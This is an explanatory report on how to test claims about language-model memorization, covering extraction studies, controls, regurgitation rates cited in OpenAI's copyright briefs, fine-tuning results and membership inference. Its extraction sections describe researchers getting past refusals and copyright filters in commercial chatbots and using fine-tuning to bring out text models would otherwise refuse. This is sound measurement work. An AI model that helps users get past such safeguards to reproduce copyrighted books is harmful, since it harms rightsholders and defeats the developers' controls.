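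### Ten tokens or fifty

In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues tried this on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. Because the training data is public, they knew which passages the model had seen. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and an ending of either 10 or 50 tokens, and the model always generated the most likely next token.

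| Length of the ending | Training passages that the model completed exactly | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags the controls, which are texts the model can't have memorized. For 10-token endings, the floor is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training passages. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. With one-token endings the test is nearly useless, since the model got 65% of the training passages right and 58% of the controls.

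For 50-token endings, the floor is close to zero. Even 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single control that the model completed exactly, and that control turned out to contain older text the model had seen.

Short endings can also hide memorization. The researchers repeated the comparison using generation probabilities, holding the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. Some 10-token endings are nearly certain even when the model has never seen them, so a training passage needed a generation probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of memorization. For 50-token endings, the threshold was about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers found memorization in 1.06% of passages with 10-token endings and 2.64% with 50-token endings.

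Match length is also part of a dispute over fine-tuned models. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes another team for counting matches that were too short and for running no controls.

The controls need checking too, because a control dated after the end of training can still contain older text. When the researchers went through their 5,000 controls, they found 12 that contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, where the single highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

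### Four books and their controls

When the question is about one book, there is no population of passages to sample from, so the 2026 paper pairs the book with a newer one by the same author. The researchers scored every overlapping passage in each book with Llama 3.1 70B and used the highest score from the newer book as the cutoff for the older one.

The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. They used the AI model Claude to look for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each one before removing it.

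| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Cutoff | Share of the book above the cutoff | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

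Meta also trained the model on *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, but only one passage from the book exceeded the cutoff. This shows that the test doesn't label every book in the training data as memorized.

The cutoffs are tiny because the probability of generating a 50-token target is the product of 50 token probabilities. A generation probability of 10⁻²¹ works out to an average of about 38% per token. No passage in the author's own words exceeded that level in the newer Dan Brown novel, whereas passages that exceeded it covered more than two-thirds of the older one.

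In practice, the model would never produce most of that text. If a passage has a generation probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose using the term "extractable memorization" only when a passage beats its control and someone could realistically get the model to produce it. Under their illustrative budget of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

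From this study, a rightsholder could accurately say that the model has memorized 68.5% of the book, and a developer could accurately say that at most 12.3% can be extracted word for word. The 68.5% figure is the relevant one for Google's claim that a model contains no copy of its training data, because it is evidence about what the weights contain. The 12.3% figure is closer to the point for OpenAI's claim that models output verbatim excerpts only on rare occasions, because it is evidence about what a user could get, although it assumes a user who types in 50 tokens of the book and tries up to 100,000 times.

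The 12.3% figure is also based on random sampling. With beam search, using about as much computation as 20 attempts per passage, the researchers recovered 10.4% of the book word for word. That included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

The 68.5% figure is less certain than the Wikipedia results. It has no false-positive rate, because the passages overlap and the cutoff comes from a single book. The two novels also differ in a way that matching by author can't remove, because the web is full of summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*. A model that has learned the plot and characters from these may predict the book's wording somewhat better. That could explain some of the passages just above the cutoff. It is less likely to explain the 55.6% of the book that scored at least 100,000 times higher, though even there the average can be as low as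 about 48% per token.

The same few researchers produced most of this evidence. A. Feder Cooper is the lead author of both the 200-book study and the 2026 paper, and Mark Lemley, who has represented AI developers in court, worked on both. Some of the 2026 paper's other authors work at Google. The researchers have published their code, so an expert for either side can rerun the tests on other books.

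### The objection that models can complete text they never saw

Some researchers doubt that extraction shows memorization. Liu and colleagues (*Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, 2025) and Morris and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) point out that models sometimes complete a text word for word even though that exact text was not in the training data. If that were common for long, distinctive passages, a developer could answer every example in a lawsuit by saying that the model had produced the wording without memorizing it.

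Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near-duplicates of training data from the texts it treated as unseen. The first paper's texts include the US Constitution. Deleting every exact copy of a famous clause from a training set would still leave versions with different punctuation or a changed word, and a model could memorize the clause from those. The 2026 paper therefore defines a passage as unseen only if the training data contains no text within a small, fixed number of edits of it.

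They also argue that the conclusion is too broad. One test's failure to separate seen text from unseen text is no reason to reject another test that does separate them.

The reply is convincing for long passages with good controls. If models could often work out a novelist's exact wording, Llama 3.1 70B should have done about as well on the newer books as on the older ones. But the objection is right that extraction, while it shows that a model learned certain words, doesn't show which file they came from. Phi 4, for example, could complete Bible verses quoted in Coates's book without having trained on the book. A rightsholder who wants to prove that a developer used a particular copy needs other evidence, such as membership inference. The two sides may not disagree much on this, since the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang co-wrote both the first paper and the reply.

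### What a model has room for

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much information a model can store, by training many small models, partly on random data that can only be memorized. They arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure holds for a model with 70 billion weights, the limit is:

70 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 252 billion bits ≈ 31.5 gigabytes

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so 252 billion bits comes to less than a fiftieth of a bit per token. The estimate has the same weakness as the file-size argument about Stable Diffusion. It rules out the model holding all of its training data, but it doesn't rule out the model holding a particular book. Even at a full byte per character, *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 2.2 million bits, so 252 billion bits could hold more than 100,000 novels of that length, if they held nothing else.

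### What controlled training adds

Studying a finished model can show that it memorized one book and not another, but can't easily show why. The first book may have appeared in the training data hundreds of times, or its sentences may be simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training their own models and choosing at random what went into the training data.

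The researchers trained their main models in pairs, with either one or eight billion weights and on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra material mixed in, including book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random whether to insert each extra item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed documents from the web text that matched the extra items. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

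The items inserted zero times are nearly ideal controls because they differ only by chance from the items the model saw. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether a 2025 novel is similar enough to a 2003 novel to serve as its control.

Memorization depended on both the number of copies and the amount of other text. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. When the extra material appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if it had been spread throughout. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize something.

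Given these results, a developer who tells regulators that memorization is an unavoidable accident has to explain why it could not remove duplicates or put sensitive material early in training. A developer could also cite Hubble as evidence that training on more data reduces memorization. That holds if the number of copies stays the same, as it did in the experiment, but a larger collection of web text may also contain more copies of a popular book.

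Hubble may also help explain the contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. When the number of copies was controlled, passages from popular books were barely easier to memorize than passages from obscure ones. This fits the idea that models memorize famous books mainly because so many copies and excerpts are online. But the largest Hubble model has eight billion weights and was trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used for Llama 3, so the effect of popularity might be greater in a commercial model.

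The experiment also showed that two reasonable tests can give different results for the same model. One of the larger models assigned a measurably higher average probability to Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times in its training data than to passages that had not appeared. A test that required the model to reproduce the text exactly found no difference until the passages had appeared 16 times. A developer could truthfully report that the exact-reproduction test found no difference at four copies, even though the probability test found one.

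### Why a low score doesn't clear a model

Wei and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds, and one of their results shows how a test can miss what a model has memorized. They inserted chat logs in which each username belonged to a person with a particular set of traits. When they gave a model a username and had it choose among ten sets of traits, it did little better than chance. When they gave it the traits and had it choose among ten usernames, its best accuracy was 34%, for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had not linked the usernames to the traits.

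The length of the prompt can make an even larger difference. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same both times, so a developer who had reported the first result as the amount memorized would have understated it by a factor of about six.

Small details of the scoring can also cause a test to miss memorized text. The book tests allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a single token outside that list gives the whole 50-token target a score of zero. A model that learned the British edition of a novel might therefore fail on the American one. Allowing a few differences between the output and the target helps, but the test still misses text that the model can reproduce only from prompts nobody has tried.

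A developer can report that a specific test, with specific prompts and a specific cutoff, found no memorization of a book. This is some evidence that the model has not memorized the book, especially if the developer used long prompts and tried several methods. To rule out memorization, the developer would still need to search the training data and find neither the book nor close copies of its text.

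## Testing memorization claims on commercial services

Someone who sees only a service's outputs can still prove memorization by getting the model to reproduce a text. If the attempt fails, the model may still have memorized the text, because the failure could be due to a refusal, a filter or too few attempts.

### Working from outputs alone

Without token probabilities, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that the model generates 0.1% of the time. The usual 50-token test also works poorly on chatbots, because they tend to respond to a piece of text instead of continuing it.

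Filters hide some of what a model has memorized, and OpenAI has described one of its filters in court papers. On September 4, 2026, it asked a federal court in New York to rule in its favor in several copyright cases without a trial. It filed two briefs titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, one on books (2026) and one on news articles (2026). According to the brief on books, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and screens outputs as the models generate them. Because comparing every output with hundreds of billions of words of training data isn't feasible, OpenAI ran tests to find passages that its models were more likely to regurgitate and loaded them into a Bloom filter, a compact table that lets software check whether a string is probably on a list. A regulator could ask for the results of those tests, which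 would be better evidence of memorization than most outsiders could collect.

Services also change without notice. Ahmed and colleagues limited their experiments to one month, from mid-August to mid-September 2025, so that they could test the same books on all four models. By the end of November, Anthropic's chat product no longer offered the version of Claude they had used. Even within that month, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the same one. Anyone running such a test should keep the version name, the date, the settings and the raw outputs, because the test may be impossible to repeat.

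Finally, every query costs money, which limits how many books a researcher can try.

### Getting whole books out of four services

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so the list is not a random sample. For each book, they gave the model a short piece of the opening, typically from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they repeatedly asked the model to keep going, without supplying any more of the text. They stopped when the model refused, when it wrote something like "THE END", or when they reached a preset number of requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to overcome this.

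An output tens of thousands of words long will rarely match a book exactly. The researchers therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact blocks. Their software works in three steps:

1. It finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart, then discards any result shorter than 20 words.
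3. It joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any block shorter than 100 words.

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the surviving blocks ÷ words in the book

If an output reproduces 70 words of a novel, changes one word and reproduces the next 50, the block adds 120 words to the count, but five exact 20-word sentences from five different chapters would add nothing. The measure also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order, so it tends to underestimate how much text the model reproduces. The shortest block that counts is well over twice as long as the usual 37-word standard, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation for any text the measure counts.

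These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run per model. The costs cover only the requests to continue, not the initial attempts.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
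| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, no model got past the opening. The researchers also tried a matched control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed at the opening, as expected. This is only one control book, but the 100-word minimum already guards against chance matches.

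A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700. GPT-4.1's score also depends heavily on where it stopped, at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more, so the 4.0% isn't the share of the book that GPT-4.1 had memorized.

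The table also isn't a ranking of the four models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one. For Gemini, the settings alone made a large difference to how much text they extracted.

All of this concerns models from 2025. There seems to be no similar public test of the models on sale in late 2026. The evidence in court concerns even older models, which in the book authors' case run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. A regulator who wants to know about a current model would have to commission a new test or get figures from the developer.

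### The reply that nobody uses a chatbot this way

Developers tend to answer such results by pointing to the effort needed to produce them. In its brief on news articles, OpenAI described one set of prompts, which its own expert had used to try to induce regurgitation, as techniques "no ordinary user would conceive of, let alone deploy".

This is fair as a statement about ordinary use. Hardly anyone will send a chatbot 480 requests, at a cost of $120, to get a slightly garbled copy of a paperback, and Ahmed and colleagues concede that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But they also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The whole Gemini run cost less than a cup of coffee, although Gemini's copyright filter sometimes returned an empty response and the researchers adjusted their settings to reduce this.

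This reply, like OpenAI's earlier answer to The New York Times, doesn't help with claims about the weights. If the tester supplies a sentence and gets back 9,000 words of the book without a web search, those words were in the weights. Google made its "no copy of the training data" claim in 2023, before Gemini 2.5 Pro existed. If Google repeated the claim about that model, and meant that the weights contain no substantial part of any book, the claim would be wrong.

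OpenAI's brief on books has the same problem. OpenAI told the court that the model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". It also reported that the authors' expert got a continuous 1,899-word excerpt from *A Game of Thrones* after more than 5.3 million prompts. OpenAI presented this as a small result because the excerpt is only 0.62% of the novel and most of the prompts included passages from the authors' books. But 1,899 words is about 50 times the usual minimum for showing memorization. Unless the prompt contained those words, the model had learned them. A few pages before reporting the excerpt, OpenAI explains that models can encode passages that recur often in the training data, and that researchers sometimes call this memorization.

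### Where the 0.00012% figure comes from

Claims about ordinary use need a rate, and one rate has been circulating since September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, a trade-press explainer, gives it as 0.00012%, with a caption saying that courts dispute it. It comes from OpenAI's brief on news articles. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles at issue and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation:

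24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0000012 = 0.00012%

The denominator is therefore conversations, and a conversation can contain many outputs. The brief on books confirms this indirectly. It reports that a search of 95 million outputs from the same 20 million conversations found 14 instances, and it gives the rate as 0.00007%, which is 14 divided by 20 million. Dividing by 95 million would give a rate almost five times lower.

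| What the search covered | Hits | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, by OpenAI's expert | 24 | 20 million conversations | 0.00012% |
| Books, by OpenAI's expert | 14 | 20 million conversations | 0.00007% |
| The same 14 hits, counted per output | 14 | 95 million outputs | 0.000015% |
| Books, by the authors' side | 31 | 108 million conversations | 0.00003% |

The 0.00012% applies to conversations, so the 24 hits come to roughly 250 regurgitations per billion outputs. If it applied to outputs, it would mean 1,200 per billion.

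OpenAI's expert limited the numerator to text from the works in the lawsuits, leaving out the rest of the training data, such as song lyrics and other newspapers. The figure therefore can't be the rate at which ChatGPT regurgitates training text in general. Most of the matches were also shorter than the 37-word standard that researchers use, so applying that standard would lower the rates further. The longest verbatim passages in the news cases were 29 and 43 words, and all but two of the 14 book passages were 32 words or shorter.

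The sample also has to represent the conversations people have with ChatGPT. Outsiders couldn't have counted anything without a court order. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations, as PPC Land reported, and OpenAI (2025) formally objected. A regulator relying on the rate should ask how OpenAI drew the sample, which model versions it covers, and whether it includes conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Chance matters less, because if the hits are independent, finding 24 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.00008% and 0.00018%.

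According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, from 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News papers down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These rates can't all be based on 20 million conversations, because a single hit in that sample would be 0.000005%. The Intercept's expert must have used a larger sample or counted something else, such as outputs. The figures also come from one side's brief. Even so, experts on both sides searched real conversations and found very little, which is good evidence for OpenAI's word "rare", at least for these works and for ChatGPT with its filters on.

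Regurgitation rates on a commercial service are much better evidence of what the service outputs than of what the model's weights contain, since filters can hide memorized text. Experts for The New York Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis tried to get around this with more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI hasn't released. The models reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, in the works they did reproduce, less than 4.4% of the text on average. OpenAI cites these numbers because they are low, but they are also evidence that its models had memorized parts of some articles.

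### What zero hits can show

A test that finds nothing still leaves room for a low rate. The rule that it takes about 3 ÷ P attempts to see a passage with generation probability P also works in reverse. After n independent attempts with no hits, the highest rate that the result can't comfortably rule out is:

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Zero hits in 10,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.03%, or 300,000 per billion. That is 250 times the figure OpenAI's expert got from the conversation logs, although the two figures measure different things. A developer who reports no hits in 10,000 prompts has ruled out common regurgitation but not rare cases.

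In a test described in OpenAI's brief on news articles, the company's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the formula, the rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.0044%.

But the 68,000 outputs aren't independent, because there were nearly 100 for each article. If a model had memorized a few articles thoroughly and the rest not at all, the number of articles the expert tried would matter most. Finding no regurgitation in 710 articles is still consistent with the model regurgitating up to about 0.4% of articles when prompted in this way. In an archive of a million articles, that would be up to 4,000. So the result puts a strong limit on how often outputs contain regurgitated text, but a much weaker one on how many works are affected.

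### A disputed measurement on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at some task. OpenAI and Google both offer it as a paid service. It can also bring out memorized text that a model would otherwise refuse to produce, and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported a dramatic case of this. (Xinyue Liu, the lead author, is not the Liu behind the 2025 paper on models completing text they never saw.)

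One research team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, using books by one author. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from a book that wasn't in the fine-tuning examples and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. They did this for 81 books. The models reproduced "up to 85-90%" of some books, by the team's measure, and the longest single passages exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

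The first number depends on what counts as a match. The team counted a word of the book as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in any output. They excluded five-word runs already in the prompt.

In September 2026, Cooper, who had helped develop near-verbatim recall, published a detailed objection. Prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the paper and hoped to cite it in court. Cooper argues that the coverage figures are invalid because of problems that compound each other.

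A five-word match is too short to show memorization, because any competent writer of English will produce some of a novel's five-word phrases by accident. These models had many chances to do so, since a book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and a match anywhere in the book counts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the team reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no output shared a run of more than 20 words with its own excerpt.

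The prompts may also reveal the text. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Alma took the night ferry to the island", and the summary says that Alma, a retired judge, leaves by the night ferry and reaches the island. A model could write the novel's sentence by following the summary. All eight words would still count as memorized, because the summary and the sentence share no five-word run.

The team hadn't run the procedure on books published after the models were trained, a matched control that would show how much these two problems inflate the scores. It did run a control in which it fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, and it called the result "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after that fine-tuning. As Cooper says, the team can't treat 19.4% as close to nothing in a control and also count it as a fifth of a book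 in the main results.

Cooper doesn't dispute the long passages. Nobody could reproduce 200 words of a novel in exact order from a plot summary. Cooper also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in commercial models, and worked on an earlier study that used fine-tuning to extract newspaper articles from ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026. The new version doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it contains material relevant to most of the objections. It reports coverage by match length, so readers no longer have to rely on the five-word figure. Its abstract no longer uses the phrase "near-zero extraction", as the original did in March, and now claims only that fine-tuning on synthetic text yields far less extraction.

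The revised paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance, by scoring each of 30 books against outputs the models wrote for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 48.5% for books by other authors. This is a useful control for common phrases and suggests that chance alone doesn't produce the two higher averages. It can't detect leaks from the prompts, though, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the right names and events.

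To test for leaks, the team checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original excerpt led to longer matches. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. This is decent evidence that leaks don't explain the long passages, which Cooper had already accepted. The check used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it doesn't measure how many of the short matches behind the coverage score come from the prompt.

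The two sides also disagree about what the results mean for the book market. The paper suggests that users could extract much of a book with little effort, and that such copies could replace the original. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Those outputs are scattered fragments, and the user would need the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper's argument is stronger on this point. But Liu and colleagues have a second concern, which applies even if nobody rebuilds a book. A customer who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author's style may publish that author's sentences without knowing it.

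Another experiment shows why a commercial model's refusals are poor evidence about its weights. Before Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B to follow instructions, the model had 92% coverage, and the longest passage was 2,680 words. Afterward, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages have the same five-word problem as the others, but a 2,680-word passage can't be an accident. The rebound suggests that the instruction training had hidden much of the text without removing it.

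A rightsholder writing to a regulator can safely cite the passages of several hundred words as evidence that these models memorized parts of the books. Before anyone cites 85% to 90% as the share of a book that a model memorized, the team would need to run the same procedure on novels the models can't have seen and report the scores.

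## Testing whether a particular work was used in training

A developer may tell a regulator that it trained only on licensed text, that it honored publishers' opt-outs, or that a certain novel was never in its training data. Extraction can sometimes refute such a claim but can't confirm it, because a model may have trained on a novel without memorizing it.

The claims need restating before anyone tests them:

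- "We used only these sources" becomes: no document in any stage of this model's training came from anywhere else.
- "We honored opt-outs" becomes: we trained on no page collected from this site after this date.
- "We did not use this novel" becomes: the training data contained no copy or near-copy of it.

Whether a developer honored an opt-out can depend on whether the opt-out covered a website or the works published there. A developer that stopped collecting from a newspaper's website may still have trained on copies of the same articles from other sites, which would breach only an opt-out that covered the articles themselves.

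### Scoring an item

Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models that sort records into categories. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because they grew out of privacy research.

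With a language model, the basic test has three steps:

1. Score the item by how well the model predicts it, usually with the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Score items known to be outside the training data in the same way.
3. Set a threshold that few of the outside items exceed, and call anything above it a member.

The test looks for a slight improvement in prediction, so it can work even if the model can't reproduce the text. But some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it, so most methods try to correct for that. One of the simplest compares the model's score with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, can shrink the text.

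The true-positive rate is the share of members (texts used in training) that the test correctly identifies. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. A test used to support an accusation should have a threshold that produces very few false positives, and a test with a good AUC may still identify few members at that threshold.

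### Old members and newer non-members

Early results on large language models looked promising. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. The best published method identified 43.2% of the members with a false-positive rate of 5%.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) then built a classifier that counted how often each word appeared in an article, without using a language model. It caught 94.7% at the same false-positive rate. Checking only whether an article mentioned a date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) reports the same flaw, and the most useful words for its classifier were mostly years.

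A method can therefore do well on WikiMIA by telling old text from new. Das and colleagues found differences of this kind in all eight datasets they examined, including one made of book excerpts. Choosing members and non-members from adjacent months reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so scientific papers from that month mention it far more often than papers from February do.

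Cooper and colleagues also used newer books as controls in their memorization tests. The flaw is less serious there, because those tests found very large gaps in scores, while membership inference usually relies on small ones. A regulator who receives a membership inference test can ask for a classifier that uses only the texts. If it can separate the supposed members from the non-members, the test may have relied on the same differences between the texts, and its reported error rates can't be trusted.

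### Results on fair comparisons

Developers usually shuffle training data, which makes a fair comparison possible. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models from the Pythia family partway through training. Text that a model had already been trained on served as members, and text scheduled for later in training served as non-members. Word-count classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart, and neither could the six membership tests. The tests' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and at a false-positive rate of 1% they identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of members, compared with 1% for guessing.

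Stronger tests need far more computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of a dataset. Some of these models had trained on any given item and others hadn't, so the researchers could check which group the target model resembled. With realistic training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. Of the 1,000 items that the test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

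Those models had at most about a billion weights, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the exercise for a large commercial model. For many items, retraining the model with the data in a different order could also change whether the test flagged them.

The latest broad comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), ran 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, using non-members checked against the full training data. Two methods, including the simple zlib method, reached the best AUC, 0.68. Results varied widely with the kind of text. The better methods averaged 0.88 on a collection of school math problems but 0.57 on web pages about math and 0.50 on academic papers. An expert who has measured a test's error rates on math problems therefore can't assume that the same rates apply to novels.

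Membership inference also depends on how many copies of a text are in the training data. In the Hubble experiment, where Wei and colleagues inserted texts at random, the best of four tests had an AUC of 0.55 for passages from obscure books that appeared once. The AUC rose to 0.62 for four copies, 0.81 for 16 and over 0.99 for 64. Membership inference therefore works best on text that appears all over the web, but a positive result for such text does little to identify whose copy the developer used.

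### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a developer used 10% of the works in a catalog, and a test catches 5% of used works with a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that a flagged work was used is:

(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 36%

In a catalog of 1,000 works, the test flags five of the 100 that the developer used and nine of the 900 that it didn't. A positive result therefore raises the chance that a work was used from 10% to 36%. But a rightsholder who made an accusation after every positive result would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

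A negative result is even weaker evidence. The developer used 95 of the 986 works that the test doesn't flag, so if a developer reports that a novel tested negative, the probability that the novel was used falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

The 5% detection rate in this example is already twice the best rate that Wang and colleagues measured. A higher rate would help, but even if a test caught every used work, only 92% of the works it flagged would have been used, given a false-positive rate of 1%. The base rate also affects the result from Hayes and colleagues. In their study, 713 of the 1,000 top-ranked items were in the training data, but so were half of all the items. If only 10% of the items had been in the training data, the same error rates would have reduced the share among the top-ranked items to about 22%.

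The two sides may also disagree about the 10% starting probability. If a developer admits using a pirated collection that includes the novel, that probability is close to 100%, and a membership test adds almost nothing.

### Why outsiders can't establish the false-positive rate

The calculation above takes the 1% false-positive rate as given. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can know this rate for ordinary text. For a novel, the relevant rate is how often the test would flag that novel in models trained without it. Measuring that would mean retraining the developer's model without the novel, probably many times.

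Testers therefore score other texts and assume the novel would have scored similarly if the model had not been trained on it. Newer texts differ from the novel in date and subject. Comparing works published just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces that difference, but it helps only with works from around that time. The developer may also have misstated the cutoff, or collected the relevant source a year before it.

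Comparing how easily a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts is an unreliable test of whether it trained on the published version. The final version is probably more polished, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still find the *Harry Potter* version easier to predict, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

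Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. They describe how a company accused in court could use this to discredit an auditor. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because natural language is so repetitive.

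I think the argument is right about proof.

A weak test can still help a regulator decide which records to ask for. The argument against the tests also applies mainly to outsiders. A developer that set aside a random sample of documents before training could measure the false-positive rate on that sample, although it could simply search its training data instead.

### Planting markers before training

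A publisher can get a known error rate by adding a random string to its text before anyone trains on it. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and keeps the other 999 private. It hides the chosen string in the code of its web pages, where crawling software will collect it but readers won't see it. When a new model comes out, a tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings.

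The reasoning is the same as for the conformal p-value. If the model never trained on the marker, the chosen string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so a first place gives p = 0.001. More generally, if the tester counts any place in the top k out of N strings as a positive:

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

The lottery guarantees that the controls are similar enough, so nobody has to argue about that. The rest of the training data doesn't matter. But the newspaper has to prove that it made the draw beforehand, which it could do by depositing the full list with a third party. The string should also be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to quote it.

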